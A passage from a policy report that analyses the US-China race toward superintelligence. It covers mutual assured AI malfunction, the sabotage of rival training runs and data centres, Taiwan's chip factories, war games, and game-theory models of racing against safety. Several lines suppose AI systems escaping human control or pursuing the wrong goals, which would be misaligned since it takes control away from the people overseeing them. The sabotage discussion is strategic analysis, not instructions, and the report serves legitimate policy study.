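5. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might stop the project without starting an all-out nuclear war.

The belief that makes the race seem necessary also gives whichever country is losing a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but they doubt it could, because the project would need so much power, equipment and staff. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

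The argument is strong, but it shows only that China would have some reason to attack, which may not be enough. Suppose China thinks that if it does nothing, there is a chance *q* that the United States will dominate it, which it counts as a loss of *D*. An attack has a chance *s* of preventing this and a chance *e* of causing a nuclear war, which China counts as a loss of *N*. Attacking is better if *s* × *q* × *D* is greater than *e* × *N*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than (*e*/*s*) × (*N*/*D*). The table applies this condition to two kinds of attack, with made-up odds.

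| Attack | Chance of preventing dominance | Risk of nuclear war | Attack if *q* exceeds (nuclear war as bad as domination) | Attack if *q* exceeds (nuclear war five times as bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| Missile strike | 60% | 20% | 33% | never |

On these numbers, China would sabotage an American project on fairly slight suspicion, but it would never bomb one if it thought American domination was less than a third as bad as nuclear war. If it thought domination was half as bad, it would bomb only if the chance of domination was above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman assume a much greater fear of domination, because they count being at an enemy's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to a state. Chinese leaders might see it that way, since American domination could end Communist Party rule, but so could a nuclear war.

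The two cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI as evidence that states do attack. In the game, the countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. This is some evidence, but people take risks in a game that they might not take when real cities are at stake.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States would face two dangers even if it avoided war. It could lose control of the superintelligence. And since a system able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower Americans, the company, official or agency in charge of it could stage a coup. The secrecy of a crash programme would increase the danger of a coup.

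### The promise a winner can't make

The United States could try to reassure China by promising to treat it well after winning the race. Aschenbrenner expects the democracies to offer China a deal once they are far enough ahead. But a country that can do as it likes after winning has little reason to keep its earlier promises, and its rival knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon argued in 1995 that it can cause a war between two governments that would both prefer a settlement.

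Suppose the United States and China are disputing things worth 100 points. If they fought today, China would expect to win 45 points and the United States 55, but each would lose 15 points to the war, leaving China with 30 and the United States with 40. A permanent deal that gave China 40 points and the United States 60 would be better for both. But suppose China expects an American breakthrough that would leave it with only 5 points if it fought later. After the breakthrough, China would have to accept any offer above 5, so the United States would have no reason to keep giving it 40. China would therefore do better to fight now and get 30 points than to wait and get about 5.

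The result depends on how much damage the war would do to China. If the damage were 45 points instead of 15, fighting now would leave China with nothing, and even a bad deal later would be better. Nuclear weapons increase the potential damage, so they make a deliberate war less likely here than in most historical cases of a rising power and a declining one, but they do much less to discourage sabotage.

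Katzke and Futerman point out that a public pledge is a weak guarantee, since a government that breaks one loses only some of its credibility. Even a sincere American president could not bind the next one. Katzke and Futerman put more hope in a verifiable agreement not to build superintelligence, made before either country was far ahead. In their view, both countries would hold back if each could be confident that the other would. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. This seems too optimistic, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public, and they use the same chips and many of the same engineers for their commercial products and their most advanced research.

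### Deterrence by sabotage

The commitment problem applies to both countries, since China couldn't credibly promise to be a kind winner either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this shared fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Eric Schmidt's think tank had called for moonshots two months earlier.

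"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power will let another get far ahead in AI, because a leader that loses control of its system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control has its rivals at its mercy. Rivals will therefore sabotage any serious bid for dominance, and a leader that understands this won't make one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

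*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses, starting with spying on a rival's AI companies. The next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a model's training. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply follow, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, cyberattacks would usually be enough.

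Hendrycks and colleagues also attack the commission's proposal directly, picturing a compound in the American desert, full of chips and researchers, that satellites could easily spot and missiles could easily hit. This isn't quite fair, because the commission asked for contracts with companies and didn't ask for a single site. The criticism applies better to the cluster that Schmidt's think tank wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues would put large data centres in remote places so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city, whereas the think tank chose a base near Washington.

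To keep MAIM stable, each side would have to know which acts belong to which rung of the escalation ladder, so that it didn't mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Each would also need to see enough of the other's work to tell a bid for superintelligence from a chatbot service. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to improve their cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to bombs, and to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. It also proposes that states agree not to put their data centres out of reach of attack, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. It estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

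Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. They expect a state that wants better AI to accept inspections in return for not being sabotaged, because it would first have to reassure its rivals.

### What a saboteur can see and hit

To sabotage a rival's AI project, a state has to know what to target. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the chips inside are doing, and AI could start improving itself without any new buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether they were keeping to the rules, so no human inspector would learn their secrets. They admit this is speculative. In the meantime, an AI company that improves its security to protect its lead also makes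 it harder for a rival to tell whether the company's progress is cause for alarm.

It is also unclear which project should trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold, because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. AI improves gradually, and there may be no single model that clearly gives its owner dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems with no neat technical solution. They want the powers to agree on thresholds, but they also say a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival thinks its project too risky, which leaves the decision to whichever government is most nervous or understands AI least.

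Dispersal makes physical attacks less useful. A developer can train a model across several sites and keep copies of its parameters elsewhere, so bombing one building might delay it by only weeks. Chinese companies have also rented much of their computing power in Southeast Asia, and the United States might have had to attack Malaysia to destroy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* responds that an attacker could strike many data centres or threaten other valuable targets. That is possible, but these are the most escalatory options and carry the greatest risk of war.

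Cyberattacks carry less risk but achieve less. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. A delay of several months would matter in an AI race, because the American lead is about that long. But a saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly against a victim that was looking for intruders. The leader may also be better at keeping them out, because it can use the best model to find flaws in its own software, as the companies in Project Glasswing did. If so, MAIM would protect the follower least when it was furthest behind.

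Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. The paper notes that training runs often go wrong anyway, so a victim may not realise that anyone has interfered. That helps a saboteur who wants to slow a rival down, but a government that blames its engineers for a failed run hasn't learned that trying again is pointless.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation. They also write that rich companies are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. If both claims were true, China would probably be sabotaging those projects, or the companies would be holding back for fear of sabotage. There is little public sign of either. China may be sabotaging the projects secretly, or it may not think the companies are close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk. It may also not believe that superintelligence would be decisive.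 MAIM is therefore better understood as a proposal than as a description of the current situation.

The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate, but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. MAIM most lacks assurance. A threat to sabotage China's project unless it stops will work only if China believes stopping would keep it safe. If the United States kept building while China stopped, China would have no reason to believe that.

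### Taiwan's chip factories

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so China could badly damage American AI without attacking the United States. Katzke and Futerman name chip factories as likely targets of a pre-emptive attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention them as targets for covert sabotage. A blockade of Taiwan would have much the same effect.

A blockade would be a poor way to stop a project that was about to succeed, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running and the blockade would mainly affect the models of later years. It would be far more useful in a race that lasted most of a decade and needed many times more chips than exist today. Either way, China would risk a war with the United States and enormous damage to its own trade.

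American export controls make this calculation slightly worse. As long as Chinese developers could buy the best chips from Taiwan, China had its own reason to keep the factories working. The tighter the controls, the less China would lose if the factories closed. It would still lose something, because Chinese companies use Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and buy many ordinary Taiwanese chips that the controls don't cover.

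Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and whether there is a war will probably depend more on politics than on chips. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to the island. According to Jiji Press's *中国、対日圧力を多角化* (2026), the commission thinks China will use Taiwan's local elections in 2026 and presidential election in 2028 to judge whether it can achieve unification politically. If China decides it can't, it may restrict shipping or impose a blockade. The commission believes the next 24 months could shape relations across the strait for years, and it warns that Trump's delays in selling arms to Taiwan weaken deterrence. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* adds that the commission found Chinese forces still making steady progress towards being ready to invade in 2027, despite purges of their commanders.

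China could be ready to invade without having decided to, but if its leaders came to believe that American AI would soon make an invasion hopeless, they would have a reason to act earlier. Advocates of racing who expect superintelligence by the end of the decade should worry about this, because the period when China feared losing its chance would overlap with the one that already concerns the commission.

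Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home. That would reduce the damage China could do, though new factories take years to build. Domestic production might also make Taiwan less important to Washington, and so make American promises to defend it less convincing.

### Getting through a rival's breakthrough

A different approach is to make losing the race less dangerous. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND researchers who reviewed MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), later helped to develop this approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself a danger to the United States. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt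 and to develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. It doesn't propose a way to win the race or slow it down.

The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country with a second-strike capability can "ride out" an attack. The Cold War became more stable once both sides could do this, because neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. Similarly, a government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. This also eases the commitment problem, because a loser that could still defend itself wouldn't have to rely on the winner's promises.

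Rideout conflicts with MAIM on one important point. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be resilient, while Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to bid for dominance. The United States might protect its data centres only to ride out a crisis, but China could see this as the first step in an American bid for dominance. Better protection for power grids, hospitals and nuclear command networks would be less alarming, since it wouldn't help anyone build superintelligence.

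The strategy would fail if superintelligence were as powerful as its strongest advocates believe, because no defence prepared in advance would be good enough. But if superintelligence gave its owner only a large advantage, preparation could decide how much the owner gained from it. So the United States can partly influence whether a Chinese lead would be decisive even against a nuclear rival (premise 5).

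### What the players of Two Moonshots did

RAND has used an exercise called Two Moonshots to explore how Americans might react to a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise, in which players advised the president. In the scenario, intelligence agencies first told the players that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered to be AGI and asked for the government's help.

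The players had trouble judging whether either claim was true. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and sometimes suggested letting AI companies use sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first would give anyone a lasting advantage.

The players' advice depended largely on their opinions on that question. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

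The exercise provides no evidence of what China would do, and six runs are too few to predict what a real president would choose. But they show people making risky choices because of a belief about AGI that they could not check. The belief that the first country to build AGI will dominate could therefore cause a crisis even if it is false. The $200 billion trigger in the exercise was also modest, at less than a third of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

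### Why China might not attack

Advocates of racing have three good answers to all this. The simplest is that China might not see the decisive moment coming. Katzke and Futerman reply that a China unaware of superintelligence wouldn't be racing. But a government can know that superintelligence matters without knowing that an American company will build it next month, and a sudden improvement in software could come without warning. This makes a last-minute attack less likely, but it doesn't rule out an earlier one, because a government that expects no warning might decide to act while it still can.

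Nuclear deterrence is a stronger answer. The United States could retaliate for an attack on its data centres, and China couldn't be sure how far the retaliation would go. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States had an overwhelming advantage and China had no bomb, yet the Americans let China carry out its first test in 1964. They hadn't attacked the Soviet Union in the 1940s either. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state has bombed a nuclear power's weapons programme to stop it from getting further ahead.

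This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that China would launch missiles at an American data centre. It is less reassuring than it looks, because none of those governments believed that a rival was about to make their deterrent useless. It also has little bearing on sabotage, because a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to a corrupted training run wouldn't be credible, and the United States might not even know who had corrupted it.

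The best answer to the sabotage argument is that China may prefer to copy. Theft would give it the technology at less risk, while sabotage would only delay the United States. Stalin responded to the American nuclear monopoly by stealing what he could and building his own bomb. So far Chinese AI companies have stayed within months of the American frontier by reading published research, training on American models' outputs and using American chips. China has little reason to risk a war while it can still hope to catch up or even win.

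Katzke and Futerman reply that copying also defeats the purpose of the race, because if China steals a superintelligence, the United States will have spent a fortune building it for both countries. But if China can't steal it, China has lost its main alternative to an attack. Advocates of racing want better security at American laboratories and stricter chip controls to preserve the lead, but the better these measures work, the more reason China will have to consider sabotage.

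## The race as a game: what the formal models show

Scott Bessent argues against a pause on the grounds that "China won't pause". Even if he is right about China, the United States should not necessarily race, because a second racer may make a catastrophe more likely, and Americans would suffer from it too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how large the danger must be before his conclusion fails, but not how large it is.

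### One race at three levels of risk

The following example is original to this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The United States and China each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gains 4. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 0. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which case each country loses 100 and the other payoffs no longer apply. The chance of a catastrophe is *p* if one country races and 2*p* if both do.

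If only one country races, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 100, or 10 − 110*p*, and its rival's is (1 − *p*) × (−10) − *p* × 100, or −10 − 90*p*. If both race, each country's expected payoff is (1 − 2*p*) × 0 − 2*p* × 100, or −200*p*.

| *p* | Both hold back | You race, rival holds back | You hold back, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 10 − 2.2 = 7.8 | −10 − 1.8 = −11.8 | −4 |
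| 0.07 | 4 | 10 − 7.7 = 2.3 | −10 − 6.3 = −16.3 | −14 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 − 22 = −12 | −10 − 18 = −28 | −40 |

At *p* = 0.02, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a country's best choice whatever its rival does. Racing yields 7.8 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and −4 instead of −11.8 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get −4, although both would have got 4 by holding back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The result is also an equilibrium, because neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. "If we don't, they will" is a sound reason to race here, but it is an equally good reason to want an enforceable agreement, which would leave each side 8 points better off.

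At *p* = 0.07, each side does best by matching the other's choice. Holding back is the best reply to holding back (4 against 2.3), and racing is the best reply to racing (−14 against −16.3). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, with two equilibria, and both countries prefer the one without a race. "If we don't, they will" is now a sound argument only if the rival would race whatever America did. If the rival would hold back once it was sure of American restraint, an American decision to race leads both countries to race, and America gets −14 instead of 4.

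At *p* = 0.2, a country does best to hold back even if its rival is certain to race. Its expected payoff is −28 if it holds back alone and −40 if it races too.

With these payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when *p* reaches about 5.5%, and holding back becomes the dominant strategy at about 9.1%. Making defeat worse raises only the second threshold. If defeat meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, as it might if it led to subjugation, that threshold would rise to about 27%, while the first would stay at 5.5%. Fear of losing is therefore a reason to race only if the rival races too.

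### When a second racer adds no danger

The example assumes that two racers are twice as dangerous as one. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is *p* whether one country races or both do. If the rival is racing, a country expects −100*p* if it joins in and −10 − 90*p* if it holds back, so joining in is better whenever *p* is less than 1. At *p* = 0.5, for example, it expects −50 if it joins in and −55 if it holds back. An advocate of racing can therefore accept that AGI is extremely dangerous and still be right to favor racing, provided the rival will race anyway and American racing adds nothing to the danger.

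The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes this assumption. In its model, exactly one of two identical countries will build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

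A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, compared with 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if both keep to the normal pace. It gains by accelerating only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, in which case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, the race is an assurance game. But if one country is already accelerating, both lose *c* whether or not the other accelerates too, so *c* doesn't affect the other's choice and accelerating is always better. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

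In the formula, the temptation to accelerate also depends on how much the second country gets. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, the temptation is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the second country can copy or adopt AGI quickly enough to raise *B* to 80, the temptation falls to 4, and a much smaller danger is enough to end the dilemma. Chinese models have usually followed American ones within months, which suggests that *B* may be closer to *A* than advocates of racing assume, unless AGI makes catching up much harder.

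Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by starting with the race already under way. Each side must decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe would ruin it whether it had deployed or waited. The harm therefore cancels out when each side compares the two options. This creates a "suicide region" in which rational governments deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Tan also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

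This follows from Tan's strong assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. But a loser that kept a working nuclear deterrent would still have a good deal left, and a country that waited might give the leader time to test its system. If so, the result is much weaker. Tan proposes two remedies. One is to promise the loser a share of the prize, which amounts to raising *B*. The other is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, so that they take it into account when deciding whether to deploy, though liability could not be enforced after an extinction.

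A popular version of the argument has a similar structure. Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), says a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and firing it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". The post replies that the figure depends on how bad doom is. If victory has value *W* and doom has value −*D*, its model stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Ash also raises the problem of secrecy, which is harder to answer because even above the threshold each side needs to know that the other has stopped.

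### Trading safety for speed

Countries that race must also decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this choice before the present rivalry. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

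Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same maximum. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up.

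The result for the last case follows from the runner-up's choice. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

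The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how close the rivals are makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that sees someone right behind it cuts back on safety. But when cutting corners helps a great deal and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The zeros in the table depend on skill mattering a good deal. If *μ* were 1, two bitter enemies with no information would face a 50% risk.

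Adding teams usually makes matters worse, which is a problem for models that treat America and China as two players. The United States has several companies competing with one another as well as with China, rather than one AGI project that Washington can slow down. These companies would have to cut corners to compete with each other even if China dropped out of the race, so a government can hold back only if it can make its own companies do so.

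The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that bitter enemies consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory, which leaves out the possibility that most worries critics of racing. Two teams that thought extinction far worse than defeat would take more care than these percentages suggest.

### Danger that builds up over time

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, then repeated play, then the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI can become rational only when Root adds dangers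 that accumulate for both countries, such as that spread, misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

With the payoffs in this example, the type of game depends on how many years of risk the countries count. Suppose each racing country adds a 2% chance of catastrophe a year. Over two years, one racing country creates a risk of about 4%, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Over three years the risk is nearly 6%, which makes it an assurance game. Over six years the risk is over 11%, high enough that holding back is best whatever the rival does. A government that looks only as far as the next election may therefore race where one with a longer view wouldn't, even if both accept the same estimate of the yearly risk.

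Repeated play makes things worse in Root's model, but it can help in the one by Abraham and colleagues. They suppose that AGI may arrive in any round, and that until it does both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress. Each promises to keep to the normal pace unless the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. If AGI is probably many rounds away, this threat can keep both from accelerating, provided they earn more when both keep to the normal pace than when both race. That seems possible, since racing is expensive, though faster progress also brings in customers. As AGI gets closer and the systems become more dangerous, cooperation weakens because fewer rounds are left to punish cheating.

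### Who is ahead, and where the race ends

The leader in a race can face different choices from the follower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model of superintelligence where each country either pauses or races and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe.

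Under the formulas, if the two countries are level and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Pausing becomes the best response to a rival that keeps racing only once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

The results differ if one country is well ahead, with an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader should pause once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, even if its rival races. But the follower should keep racing against a paused leader until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. This is a problem for the proposal that America build a large lead so it can slow down safely, because the lead reduces what America gives up by pausing but doesn't give China a reason to pause too.

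Roussel and colleagues also find that restraint is easier when nobody knows whether superintelligence can be built. When they double the uncertainty in their model, the points at which evenly matched rivals should pause fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because rushing to build it is less likely to succeed. But their race still ends when somebody wins, as it does in most of these models. Real governments can't be sure that the race has an end, or that they would recognise it. Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", from the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that developing AGI faster could make the strategic situation more stable, nearly the opposite of what Armstrong's and Roussel's results on ignorance suggest.

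### Two governments in different games

Most of these models also assume that both governments agree on the risk of losing control. They probably don't, and the evidence is too thin to settle the question. In one example, Washington puts that risk, *p*, at 2% and Beijing puts it at 7%. Washington thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. Beijing thinks it is in an assurance game and would rather hold back, but it sees America racing and follows. Washington then takes this as proof that China was never going to pause, even though China raced only because America did.

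If Beijing put *p* at 20%, it would hold back even if Washington raced, and would expect a loss of 28. Washington, expecting a gain of 7.8, might not understand why Beijing was so alarmed. Neither choice in the game would give Beijing a good result, so it might turn to an option outside the game, such as the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect under MAIM.

The two governments can race even if they agree about the danger. If both put *p* at 7% but each thinks the other puts it at 2%, each expects the other to race and does the same. Each loses 14, though both would have preferred to hold back. Saying openly how dangerous they think AGI is might help, but a rival can dismiss a warning as a trick to slow it down. A warning is easier to believe from a government that is spending heavily on safety or delaying a valuable system of its own.

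### How sure each side must be

Verification, or checking what the other side is doing, matters most in an assurance game. At *p* = 0.07, a country that holds back does 1.7 better than if it had raced when its rival also holds back, and 2.3 worse when its rival races. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 2.3/(1.7 + 2.3), or about 58%. This threshold rises to 85% at *p* = 0.06 and falls to 30% at *p* = 0.08. The more dangerous the two governments think AGI is, the less reliable the inspections need to be.

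In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. At *p* = 0.02, a country certain that its rival was holding back would still prefer to race, so even perfect inspections would help only by showing when to apply the penalties.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* how hidden progress affects such an arrangement. They model two profit-seeking companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to advance at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both companies to race. When it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria, and when it is high, keeping pace is the only one.

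Faster safety research can also make restraint easier, because a company gains less by breaking away. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development, *α* how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the two dividing lines are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the danger is 0.45. When *g* is 0.5, the lines are at 0.5 and 1, so the danger is below both and racing is the only equilibrium. When *g* is 0.8, the lines drop to 0.2 and 0.4, so the same danger is above both and the only equilibrium is keeping pace.

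Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system. In the middle range, companies can still show restraint if the delay is short, but they may not if it is long, because a company that cheated would build too large a lead before its rival could respond. This worry is realistic because AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

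This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model have no agreement to check. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's companies hold back because each fears the other's response if it cheats, which works only if cheating is discovered quickly. Inspectors who reported whether a project was within an agreed limit, but not how good its AI was, might expose cheating without revealing much about how close the rivals are.

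Tan thinks verification would slow a race during development but add to the instability at the end, when one side might suddenly break out of an agreement and deploy AGI before the other could react. Aschenbrenner makes much the same objection to a treaty. The objection is stronger the faster a breakout could happen. If it took years, inspectors would have time to notice and the other government to respond. If it took weeks, each side would need to be confident of the other's restraint before it agreed to stop, and even a small doubt could restart the race.

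## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead and the slowdown dispute of 2026

A country that is well ahead can tolerate some doubt about its rival's restraint, because it has time to discover cheating and respond. Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI in the world and warns that such AI could escape human control, argues that the United States and its allies should gain such a lead over China and use part of it to be careful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to this view gradually. In October 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to build AI fast, and by September 2026 he wanted the coalition to slow down.

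### How the case changed

Most of Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is about the good AI could do, such as curing diseases. But he also worried that AI would help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, and he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies, to stop them from gaining the upper hand. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, which he called the carrot. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

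This was close to a bid for dominance, though a gentler one than Aschenbrenner's. Its success depended on the adversaries giving in. Amodei didn't yet suggest using the lead to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned from AI's benefits to its dangers. He thought an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, might be only a year or two away. He considered it futile for democracies to stop, since others would go ahead anyway, but he thought they could slow down a little. If chip controls held autocracies back for a few years, he argued, democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about the controls but thought such an "aggressively adversarial framing" was unlikely to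 end well.

Anthropic gave a figure for the buffer in May 2026, in its paper on two scenarios for 2028. In the good scenario, Washington tightens the chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American company makes a jump like Mythos, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell little AI outside a small group of autocracies, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind because of smuggled and rented chips and copied models. Beijing deploys AI faster than Washington, Chinese hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and poorer countries come to rely on cheap data centres from Huawei and Alibaba.

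The gap in the bad scenario is about the same as the real gap in 2026. Anthropic finds such a gap more alarming in 2028 because it expects AI to be far more powerful by then.

The paper barely discusses slowing down. In its good scenario the lead is still growing, whereas a country that used its lead to proceed more cautiously would see it shrink. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories already take less care, since only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A bigger lead would ease the pressure from China, but American companies would still pressure one another.

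In June Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves far too slowly for AI. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He had seen little point in the pause that some people wanted in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

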